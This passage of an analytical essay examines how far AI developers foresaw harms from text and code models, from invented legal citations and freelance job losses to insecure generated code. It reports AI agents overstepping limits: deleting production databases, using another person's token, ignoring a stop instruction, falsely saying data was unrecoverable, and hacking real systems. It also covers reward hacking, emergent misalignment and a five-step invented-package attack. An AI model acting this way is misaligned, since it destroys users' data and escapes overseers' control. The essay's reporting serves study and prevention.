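Charlotin nonetheless thinks that invented citations are not a major problem, and the only large count supports this view. Sobel, Liu and Park (2026), in *A Typology of Typos*, examined millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid citations. About 6% were defective in every year, including the years before ChatGPT, because people also get names and page numbers wrong. AI could still have added errors without causing a spike. If 6,000 of every 100,000 citations are already defective, another 100 invented ones raise the rate only from 6% to 6.1%, and the researchers stress that software struggles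 to tell the two kinds apart. Invented citations can also waste an hour of a judge's time because there is no case to find, while a patient reader can usually find the real case behind a mistyped page number.

OpenAI had some warning that ChatGPT might invent references. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues listed bad legal advice among the risks of language models and explained why models write false sentences. In November 2022, Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it was inventing papers and attributing them to real researchers. ChatGPT appeared less than two weeks later with a notice that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information". The notice did not mention references, although someone who had followed Galactica's withdrawal could have predicted false ones in legal briefs.

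### Less work for freelance writers

In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied about 1.4 million job posts on a large freelancing website from July 2021 to July 2023. They compared posts for work that ChatGPT could do, such as writing and programming, with posts for work it could not easily do, such as video editing. If the numbers of both had followed similar trends before ChatGPT's launch and diverged afterwards, ChatGPT was the likely cause. Within eight months of the launch, posts for work ChatGPT could do had fallen 21% relative to the others. Posts for writing fell most, by about 30%.

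The number of posts does not show what happened to individual writers, but a 2024 study by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou followed freelancers on another site, Upwork. After ChatGPT's release, those in the most affected occupations got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than other freelancers. A strong record of past work did not protect them, and the best freelancers may have lost more.

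Some clients may have moved to other websites, and demand for different kinds of online work may have changed for other reasons as the pandemic ended. Both studies end within about a year of ChatGPT's launch, and today's models write far better, so the early figures could easily understate the present effect. The money clients saved does not help the copywriters who lost the work.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), the best-known forecast of automation, put the probability that computers could take over the work of writers and authors at 3.8%, compared with 89% for technical writers. OpenAI came closer in March 2022, when it reported that productivity gains in copywriting and summarising were sometimes contributing to job losses and sometimes creating jobs. It published a research agenda on the labour market the same day, but that agenda was for its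 coding models. Eight months later it released ChatGPT without an estimate of how much work writers might lose.

### Better stories that resemble each other

A person who gets a good idea from a chatbot can't know how many others got the same one. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested the consequences in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories.

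Readers rated stories by people who could get five ideas from the tool about 8% more novel than stories by people working alone, and the weaker writers improved most. But the tool also reduced variety across the collection. Software that compares the meaning of texts found that stories by people offered a single idea were 10.7% more similar to one another than the unaided stories.

Later experiments suggest that this depends on how people use the model. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed an earlier brainstorming study and found that people who used ChatGPT to invent a toy from a brick and a fan had mostly overlapping ideas. Nine of them independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Yun Wan and Yoram Kalman (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's design, except that they had the model produce its ideas in the voices of ten very different characters. The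 resulting stories were as varied as those that people wrote without help. In a larger experiment by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, with more than 800 participants, seeing many AI ideas made people's suggestions for using everyday objects more varied, though no better.

The effect is therefore real but not inevitable, and a company could reduce it by making its model's suggestions more varied. It is harder to say whether the effect matters outside experiments. Having many similar novels or scientific hypotheses would be a loss, though similar press releases do little damage. No study has measured that loss.

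Before any of these products existed, Kenneth Arnold, Krysta Chauncey and Krzysztof Gajos had people write captions for pictures with and without suggestions like those on a phone keyboard. *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020) reports that the captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words that the software would not have predicted. More than two years before ChatGPT's release, this small experiment had shown how suggestions can make writing more predictable, but there is no sign that the warning influenced the chatbot's design.

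### More papers than anyone can read

In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily stopped accepting stories after receiving about 500 machine-written ones in under three weeks. Most came from people hoping for easy money. Capable people doing honest work can also produce a flood of submissions, as has since happened in theoretical computer science.

STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. For 2027 its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* cites increases in submissions of 50% and 66% at two similar conferences, and from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Even with the new rules, the public list for STOC 2027 showed 1,665 papers. If each paper needs three reviews, the committee's 99 members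 would each have to write or find about 50 reviews, up from 24.

Many of these papers may be good. The committee's complaint is that AI now lets people make progress on important open problems without understanding them, so that they cannot explain their results or answer questions. It also expects many more mediocre papers. Its main rules are meant to make submitting a paper cost the authors some effort again:

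- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors must give their names and agree to have the paper made public, which discourages unfinished drafts.
- An author must record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models but should say how they did so.

Papers without a video by 16 November counted as withdrawn, so the committee may have fewer than 1,665 to judge. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers can also reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow supports much of this. But he worries that judging videos will hurt people who are not native speakers of English, and that the limit of five may hurt students whose supervisors publish a lot. ICLR instead allows 20 papers per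 author, but only one for anybody who has never published at a major conference in the field.

OpenAI came close to predicting this. In its 2022 account, it noted that fully automated copywriting could be good for the people producing content but "bad for the information ecosystem as a whole". It did not say who would have to read the extra text or how much there would be. The STOC committee specified both and acted before its deadline, though other conferences' experience had already shown what to expect.

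### Who does the checking

Language models save writers time, but other people still have to do much of the checking. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a brief saves several hours, and the judge's staff then have to look up every case in it. A researcher can generate a paper in a day that takes an expert a week to assess. Volunteers who maintain free software face the same imbalance with AI-written bug reports. Writers have little reason to stop, because the extra work falls on their readers.

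Checking is getting easier too, though unevenly. Software, including a tool built by Charlotin, can compare a citation with a database of real cases in seconds. AISTATS, another machine learning conference, now gives every submission an AI-generated review to find factual errors. Feige (2026) argues in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that AI can improve both the speed and the quality of reviewing. But a program that confirms that a case exists may not detect that the case fails to support the argument, and experts still have to decide whether a correct theorem is worth anyone's time. The most effective remedies so far shift some of the work back to the writer, as STOC's video does. One southern US state's court rules now also require people filing documents to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

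Cheap writing also explains the loss of freelance work, but there the problem is the low price itself, and the client is often satisfied with the result. Editors can miss sameness for a different reason. They can read one story carefully and find nothing wrong with it, because the fault appears only when someone compares hundreds of stories.

The table applies the four tests to each harm, starting from the earliest relevant warning found.

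| Harm | Earliest forecast found | Named? | Mechanism explained? | Likelihood or scale estimated? | Acted on before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-produced disinformation | OpenAI, 2019 | Yes | Partly: cheaper text, but OpenAI expected long articles | No | Yes: staged release, then limits on output |
| Invented legal citations | Weidinger and colleagues, 2021, on bad legal advice; Galactica's critics, 2022, on false references | Only in general terms | Yes | No | Barely: a general notice about errors |
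| Less freelance writing work | Weidinger and colleagues, 2021, on harm to creative work | Yes | Partly | No; Frey and Osborne had rated most writers' risk as low | No |
| Sameness of writing | Arnold and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Only in a small experiment | No known action |
| Flood of text on readers | OpenAI, 2019, on spam; OpenAI, 2022, on the information ecosystem | Only in general terms | Partly | Not by developers; STOC did so in 2026 | Not by developers; STOC acted before its 2027 deadline |

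## Code suggestions: harms expected and harms observed

OpenAI's forecasts for code were much more specific than its forecasts for prose. In July 2021 its researchers published a description of Codex, the model behind the first version of GitHub Copilot, and discussed at length what might go wrong. GitHub had opened Copilot to invited testers a week earlier, and put it on general sale in June 2022. A month after that, Khlaaf and colleagues published OpenAI's hazard analysis. Between them, the two documents contain six forecasts that later evidence can confirm or contradict:

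| Forecast | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Programmers will trust the model too much | Its code can look right and still do the wrong thing, and novices may not notice |
| It will suggest insecure code | It learned from public code, which contains many flaws |
| It will repeat mistakes in the user's own code | It continues whatever pattern it is given |
| It will favour some software packages over others | It suggests them at different rates, which could entrench the popular ones |
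| Effects on programmers' work will be limited at first | Programmers spend much of the day on things other than writing code |
| It will rarely copy its training text word for word | A GitHub study found matches in fewer than 0.1% of cases |

### Insecure code

OpenAI tested its Codex models for insecure code before anyone outside the company could. It had them generate about 30,000 pieces of code that set up encryption, then looked for choices that experts agree are unsafe, such as keys short enough to break. Models of every size often made these choices, and the larger ones were not clearly better. OpenAI advised qualified people to review the model's code before running it.

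The first well-known outside test came a month later from New York University. Hammond Pearce had joined Copilot's waiting list within an hour of its release, according to NYU Tandon's *Award-winning Tandon researchers are exposing the flaws underwriting AI-generated code*. For *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), he and his colleagues gave Copilot 89 unfinished programs that a careless programmer could complete in a dangerous way. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot produced were vulnerable.

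Neil Perry and colleagues then studied the people using such tools in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022). Of the 47 participants who worked on security-related tasks, 33 had an assistant based on Codex. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code on most tasks and were more likely to think their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and more often reworded their requests wrote safer code. The sample was small, and a separate experiment with 58 students writing in C found that an assistant increased serious security bugs by no more than about 10%.

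*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study of 7,703 GitHub files that their programmers had credited to AI tools. Scanning software found a recognised type of weakness in 12.1% of them. Scanners miss some flaws and flag some harmless code, but this is probably closer to the rate in ordinary work than the 40% to 45% given in several articles, including The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026). Those articles mistakenly present that range as the share of all AI-written code with a known flaw. The 40% figure comes from tests for which researchers chose situations where a mistake was easy to make.

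Current models write working code far more reliably than Codex did, but the security of that code has not improved as much. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 tasks from 150 vulnerabilities in real software. Each task describes what the code should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests check whether the code works and replay an attack on it. Six leading agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and withstood the attack for only 25.1%. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports a similar gap on another benchmark, where an agent using GPT-5.4 passed the functional tests on 93% of tasks but the security tests on only 28%.

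These tests are severe because Wu and colleagues started from places where programmers had already made a dangerous mistake, and favoured the harder cases. The result therefore does not mean that three-quarters of AI-written code is open to attack. Nor does it show that the models are worse than people, since a programmer had already got each task wrong.

Veracode, which sells software for finding security flaws in code, has tested more than 100 models over four years. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average security pass rate of 56%, which has not changed. The best model in its summer round, GPT-5.5, passed 68%. Claude and GPT-6 led a later round, and *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described the progress as slow. OpenAI wrote in 2021 that it was unclear whether larger models would write safer code, and five years later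 it still seems unclear.

### Mistakes copied from existing code

A model that continues the patterns in its prompt will continue bad patterns too. OpenAI's researchers showed this in 2021 by placing three solved problems before each new one. Codex wrote worse code when those solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct. The gap remained even when the prompt told Codex to write correct code regardless of earlier bugs, and it was wider for larger models. The researchers expected the problem to persist and perhaps get worse.

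Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, ran a much more realistic version with 2026 models. They took 20 places in large C and C++ projects where a programmer had once made a memory error, deleted the code there and asked an agent to rewrite it. Each task came in two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was safe and one where it contained the same kind of error. The researchers then built the program and fed it an input known to trigger the original error.

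All five models did worse when the surrounding code was unsafe. The share of secure solutions fell by 35.4 percentage points on average, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91% to 42%. In a second set of 96 tasks, the agent wrote a new web application beside existing ones that it did not need to consult. Unsafe existing applications lowered the share of correct and secure programs by only 3.4 points, and safe ones raised it by 4.4. Copying unsafe code is therefore most harmful when an agent has to read the old code to do its job, which is usually the case in a mature project.

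The agents could often detect the flaws they had introduced. When Sun and colleagues asked them to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Instructing them to be careful with existing code reduced the copying but did not stop it, much as in 2021. A separate review after the code is written looks more promising, but someone has to request it.

Khlaaf and colleagues hoped their controls would make this hazard occasional. Sun's tasks all had similar code nearby, so the results do not show how often the problem occurs in everyday work, but they make it hard to believe that the controls have solved it.

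### Tracing real vulnerabilities to AI

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* attempts to count the flaws that reach software people use, a number that laboratory tests do not show. The name comes from "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program to an AI tool and accepts the code without reading it closely.

The team starts with public notices of security flaws. When a notice has a published fix, the software finds the lines the fix changed and searches the project's history for the edit that introduced them. It then checks that edit for the signature of an AI tool, such as a credit to Claude Code as co-author. Finally, the team uses a language model to assess whether the edit caused the flaw.

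By 24 March 2026 the radar had found 78 such cases among 46,831 notices. The monthly count rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* covers the first 74 cases, 14 of which are critical. They include programs that let an attacker run commands or get past a login. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the project, points out that models tend to repeat the same mistakes, so an attacker who finds one flaw can scan thousands of other projects for it.

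The count is certainly too low. Vibe Security Radar explains that it can't detect tools that leave no signature, and that only 24% of the notices came with a fix to trace. OpenClaw, a program that seemed to be written largely by AI, had more than 300 security notices, but the team could confirm only about 20 cases. Zhao estimated in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the real number was 5 to 10 times higher.

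The rise is harder to interpret because programmers were using AI for much more of their code by March 2026, so the number of flaws could grow even if AI-written code were as safe per line as before. Later counts would be even harder to interpret, because AI has also become good at finding old flaws. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reports that major organisations published about 2,500 serious vulnerabilities in July 2026, roughly five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. Many of those flaws may be years old.

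### Packages that do not exist

Programmers rarely write everything themselves. They install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from public registries such as PyPI for the language Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can add a package, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. A model can produce a plausible package name just as it produces a plausible court case, and this gives criminals an opening:

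1. An attacker asks a model many programming questions and notes the package names it invents.
2. The attacker uploads malicious code to the registry under one of those names.
3. A programmer asks the same model, or a similar one, for help.
4. The model suggests code that needs the invented package.
5. The programmer installs it. The name now exists, so there is no error message, and the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer.

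The attack depends on models repeatedly inventing the same package names, which they do. For *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for models anyone could download. *PackMonitor* (2026) gives the overall figure as 19.7%, with 205,474 different invented names. When Spracklen's team repeated a sample of the requests ten times, 43% of the invented names came up every time.

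Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. They invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. The downloadable model no longer did much worse than the others, but the best model was no better than the best model of 2024. All five had 104 invented names in common. Searching for names on this scale would cost an attacker about $1,160.

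So far, few criminals seem to have registered the package names that models invent. Churilov had accidentally left a list of invented names public for six months, and about 1% of them had been registered, roughly the same share as among names that had stayed private. However, at least 23 names that the models suggested had once belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed, and somebody registered another with malware after the experiment. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half the names invented by small models running on people's own computers already existed as poor-quality or lookalike packages, which a tool that only checks whether a package exists would not catch.

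OpenAI came very close to predicting this. In 2021 its researchers checked whether Codex would recommend malicious packages, including those whose names imitate common misspellings. They found the risk low overall, though Codex would complete a misspelled name if a programmer began one. But they checked only malicious packages that already existed, not names the model might make up. Khlaaf and colleagues noticed that Codex used functions that nobody had defined and libraries that the program had not loaded, but they treated this as a matter of whether the code would run. In June 2023 the security researcher Bar Lanyado publicly described the attack, and he later uploaded an empty package under an invented name, "huggingface-cli", which was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months.

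### More code, but how much more software?

OpenAI warned in 2021 that programmers might use the model to produce more code of lower quality. They would seem more efficient, but the time they saved would go into reviewing and testing. Later productivity studies fit that warning well, although the results have changed as the tools have improved.

In early 2025 the research group METR recruited 16 experienced developers for a trial with 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developers could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Before the trial they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. This is one of the clearest demonstrations of overreliance, because the developers were experts judging their own work.

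METR then ran a larger trial with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the original group finished about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, though the margins of error were wide enough to include no effect. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for. The slowdown measured in early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current tools.

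Larger studies have measured output rather than time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise. The developers may have split their work into smaller changes, and a poor change may not be bad enough to reverse. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that AI simply fills projects with poor code.

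Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. If those figures are right, most of the additional code did not become additional products, and OpenAI had correctly identified one likely reason.

OpenAI also expected overreliance to affect novices most, and Khlaaf and colleagues mentioned harm to novices' learning. In an experiment Anthropic published in January 2026, 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group finished only slightly faster and averaged 50% on a test of what they had learned, against 67% for the others. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it do the work.

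### Bug reports and the volunteers who read them

Volunteers maintain much of the free software that companies depend on, and they have to read every report of a security flaw in case it is real. curl, a program for transferring data, runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports were worthless AI-written text and only about 5% described a genuine vulnerability. Some of the false reports described functions that did not exist, and each could take several people hours to disprove. curl paid rewards for real flaws, which gave people a reason to send in guesses, and the project ended the rewards in January 2026.

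The computer scientist Justin Cappos, who helped design a US government contest for AI security tools, said the tools had done better than expected at finding and fixing complex flaws. But in NYU Tandon's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection*, Cappos also calls many AI-generated bug reports "a lot of junk". The balance changed quickly, and by April 2026 Stenberg was receiving less junk and many more good reports, and spending hours a day on them. Users gain when somebody fixes a real flaw, but the work still falls on the same few people. The record number of serious vulnerabilities that Epoch AI counted that summer must have added to their work.

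OpenAI made the observations behind this forecast in 2021. It found Codex worse than basic scanning software at discovering security flaws, and expected later models to become very good at it. It also noted that free software projects are often short of money and staff. But it focused mainly on how finding flaws would help attackers and defenders, and did not consider how thousands of reports, true or false, would affect the people receiving them.

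### Entry-level programming jobs

In 2021 OpenAI expected Codex to reduce the cost of producing software somewhat, and thought that better models might displace some programmers. It considered which languages and specialities might be affected, and whether some demographic groups would suffer more than others. It did not single out people at the start of their careers and, if anything, expected the tools to make it easier to enter the field.

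Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined the payroll records of millions of American workers for *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen almost 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held steady or grown. The economists suggest that AI replaces what people learn from books and courses more easily than what they learn on the job.

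AI is not the only possible cause. American software companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and advertisements for programmers were already falling before ChatGPT appeared. In 2022, interest rates rose and a tax change made developers more expensive to employ. However, the economists found a similar pattern among young workers in other exposed occupations, such as customer service, and it remained when they left out technology companies. The software industry's own troubles are therefore less likely to explain the whole fall. AI probably contributed, but these findings don't prove that it did.

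OpenAI expected limited effects at first, and this was right for the 2021 model, whose suggestions of a few lines did not replace anybody. But the forecast had no date or number, so a student who started a computer science degree that autumn could not have used it to judge what to expect on graduating in 2025.

### Favoured packages and copied code

OpenAI tested its prediction about favoured packages by prompting Codex 100 times to complete a line that imports machine learning software. Codex suggested TensorFlow six times and its rival PyTorch three times. OpenAI thought the effect would be small while programmers chose packages themselves, but would grow as they came to use the model like a search engine.

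Lukas Twist and colleagues found strong preferences of this kind in *LLMs Love Python* (2025). When they asked models to start projects for which Python was a poor choice, the models still chose it 58% of the time. The models also preferred long-established libraries to newer ones. Nobody has measured how much this has harmed the makers of the neglected packages.

Being a model's preferred package turned out to be less valuable than OpenAI assumed. Models often suggest Tailwind, a free tool for styling web pages, and more people use it than ever. The company behind it made money by selling extras to people who visited its website to read the instructions. In January 2026 its founder, Adam Wathan, dismissed three of its four engineers. He blamed AI, saying that visits to the instructions had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by nearly 80%. OpenAI had recognised that free packages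 can promote paid products, but not that programmers who got their answers from a model would stop seeing the promotions.

Only the forecast about copying estimated how often the problem would occur, at 0.1%. GitHub later said that about 1% of suggestions contained a passage of roughly 150 characters or more that matched the training text. GitHub probably counted matches differently, so its figure does not show that the forecast was wrong. At either rate, a product with millions of users would produce many copies. In October 2022 Tim Davis, a professor in Texas, showed Copilot reproducing large parts of his code without its licence. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI the next month, but the judge later dismissed most of their claims, partly because they had not shown identical copies. Since Copilot went on sale, GitHub had offered a filter that blocks matching suggestions.

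### Training on insecure code

The most surprising finding about insecure code came from training models on it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary programming help and receives code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

On eight selected questions, the model trained on flawed code gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested dangerous doses of sleeping pills to a bored user. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers also trained a copy on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure examples for a security class. That copy behaved normally, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. A likely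 explanation is that secretly giving people bad code fits a malicious character, and training strengthened that character in general.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, 2025), which reproduced the effect in much smaller models, reports that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. This is unusually good evidence that the result was not foreseen, because the experts answered before hindsight could affect them.

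No user is known to have been harmed this way, and no company would deliberately train a product on nothing but sabotaged code. But a related effect can arise by accident. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model which learned to cheat on programming tests during training also began to sabotage other work. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the sabotage, much as saying the insecure code was for a security class had prevented the wider harm in Betley's experiment. OpenAI had suggested removing buggy and insecure code from training data in 2021, but only so that the model would write better programs.

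### The four tests applied to code

For "before release", the table uses June 2022, when GitHub put Copilot on general sale.

| Harm | Earliest forecast found | Named? | Mechanism explained? | Likelihood or scale estimated? | Acted on before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | OpenAI, 2021 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: advice to review the code |
| Insecure code | OpenAI, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Partly: tests on encryption, then Pearce's 40% in risky situations | Partly: warnings; GitHub added a filter for common flaws in 2023 |
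| Copied mistakes | OpenAI, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the expected benefit of controls was a guess | Controls proposed, with no proof that they worked |
| Invented packages | Lanyado, 2023; OpenAI came close in 2021 | Not before release | Not before release | Not until Spracklen and colleagues, 2025 | No |
| More code to review, with less gain than expected | OpenAI, 2021 | Yes | Yes | No | No known action |
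| Favoured packages | OpenAI, 2021 | Yes | Yes, but not the loss of visitors | Only in one small test | No known action |
| Fewer entry-level jobs | OpenAI, 2021, on programmers in general | Only in general terms | Partly | No | Only a plan for research |
| Verbatim copying | GitHub, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes: under 0.1% | Yes: an optional filter |
| Overloaded maintainers | None found | No | No | No | No |
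| Bad behaviour after training on insecure code | None found | No | No | No | No; seen only in experiments so far |

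## Coding agents that act on live systems

In its early forecasts about AI-generated code, OpenAI assumed that a person would read each suggestion before it had any effect. An agent acts without that check, so its mistakes can delete a company's records or reach another company's computers before anyone sees them.

### The lost human check

OpenAI knew in 2021 that running a model's code was riskier than displaying it. To score Codex, its researchers had to run the programs the model wrote, and they ran them only in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a program from damaging the computer or reaching the network. But they advised users to review the model's suggestions, which doesn't help with a tool that acts without review.

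Many agents can ask for permission before each command, but this check is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of such requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the figure does not prove that users were careless. But a user who approves dozens of harmless commands in an hour may well approve a harmful one too, and some users turn the requests off.

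### Forecasts about actions

Researchers were considering the unintended effects of autonomous systems long before language models could act on live systems. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described "negative side effects". A robot whose only goal is to move a box across a room may knock over a vase, because its goal gives the vase no value. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so they looked for general remedies, such as penalising large changes to the surroundings. They also suggested limiting a system's access to things it could do damage with. For example, a cleaning robot should perhaps not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it would not use the water there.

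The same paper discussed reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. Amodei now runs Anthropic, whose models were involved in several of the cases below.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security advice for programmers, applied similar ideas to language models in August 2023. Its first list of LLM risks included "excessive agency", which arises when a tool can do more than its job requires, logs in with too much access, or takes serious actions without confirmation. One example is a tool that only needs to read a database but uses an account that can also delete records. OWASP recommended narrow permissions and human approval for high-impact actions. It also advised that the system receiving a command should check whether it is allowed, instead of relying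 on the model to decide.

These forecasts named the harm and explained it well, but they did not estimate how often it would happen.

### Two deleted databases

In two incidents, coding agents deleted production databases, the live databases that businesses rely on. One happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs programs. The other happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, which was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

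| Step | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Build an app, with orders to change nothing during a freeze | Routine work in a staging environment, which is a separate area for testing |
| Obstacle | The database appeared to be empty | Login details did not match |
| Permission held | Direct access to the live database | A token, or digital key, from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created it to manage web addresses, but it could also delete storage |
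| Action | Ran a command that wiped the data | Deleted a storage volume with one command, which took 9 seconds |
| Loss | Records of about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies | The live database and the backups on the same volume |
| Recovery | Lemkin restored the data, although the agent had said this was impossible | PocketOS used a three-month-old backup until its hosting company, Railway, recovered the data |

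On Saturday, the morning after the PocketOS deletion, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. By 27 April Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In September 2026 another accident with an agent led to the loss of 48,000 files.

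Each agent met an obstacle and, instead of stopping to ask, took a drastic step that nobody had requested. This closely resembles the side effect that Amodei and colleagues had described, though their example involved a vase rather than a database.

Both agents also wrote something like a confession. Replit's wrote that it had "panicked", and the one at PocketOS listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane treats this list as important evidence, but a model asked why it did something generates a plausible answer from the conversation so far, which may not describe what caused the action, so the log of commands is more reliable evidence.

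### Who was at fault

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy live systems, and gave the model standing instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. Railway gave every token full authority, required no confirmation before deleting a volume, and kept each volume's backups on that same volume. Railway's chief executive replied that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

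PocketOS had made mistakes too. It kept a working token where the agent could read it, and its latest separate backup was three months old. Crane says the company would never have stored the token if Railway had explained what the token could do. That is a fair answer about the token but a weaker one about the backups, because Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

Railway was probably best placed to prevent the loss, since a confirmation step would have protected all its customers from mistakes by any agent or tired employee. Crane similarly argues that instructions to a model are only advice, so the system that carries out the command has to enforce the limits. OWASP had recommended this almost three years earlier.

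Cursor had earlier warning that its agent could ignore a user's instructions. According to Crane, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" in December 2025, but the agent ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team then acknowledged a critical bug.

Anthropic also had evidence. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how staff asked the model to submit a code change but had not logged it in. The model found another person's access token and used it without asking. The PocketOS agent did much the same two months later, with far worse results.

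*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the model card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports destructive behaviour rates of 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6 in a later set of coding tests, compared with 18% to 25% for the newer model. The researchers supplied part of the model's output in advance, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. Anthropic's monitoring found that fewer than 0.01% of completions, or pieces of model output, got around a restriction. For a widely used model, even that share can mean many cases a day.

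### Claude on real computers and websites

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during Anthropic's own hacking exercises. The models were told that the exercises were simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

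Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed one from January 2026 because it had overlooked a set of transcripts, and it later widened the search to roughly 481 million. The false instructions explain only part of the behaviour, because Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real.

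The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a related problem with Mythos 5. It had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude had not been told to hack. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its own web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal and considers these actions much less serious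 than the hacking incidents.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was a Philadelphia site about unsolved murders, where the model submitted a form saying it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

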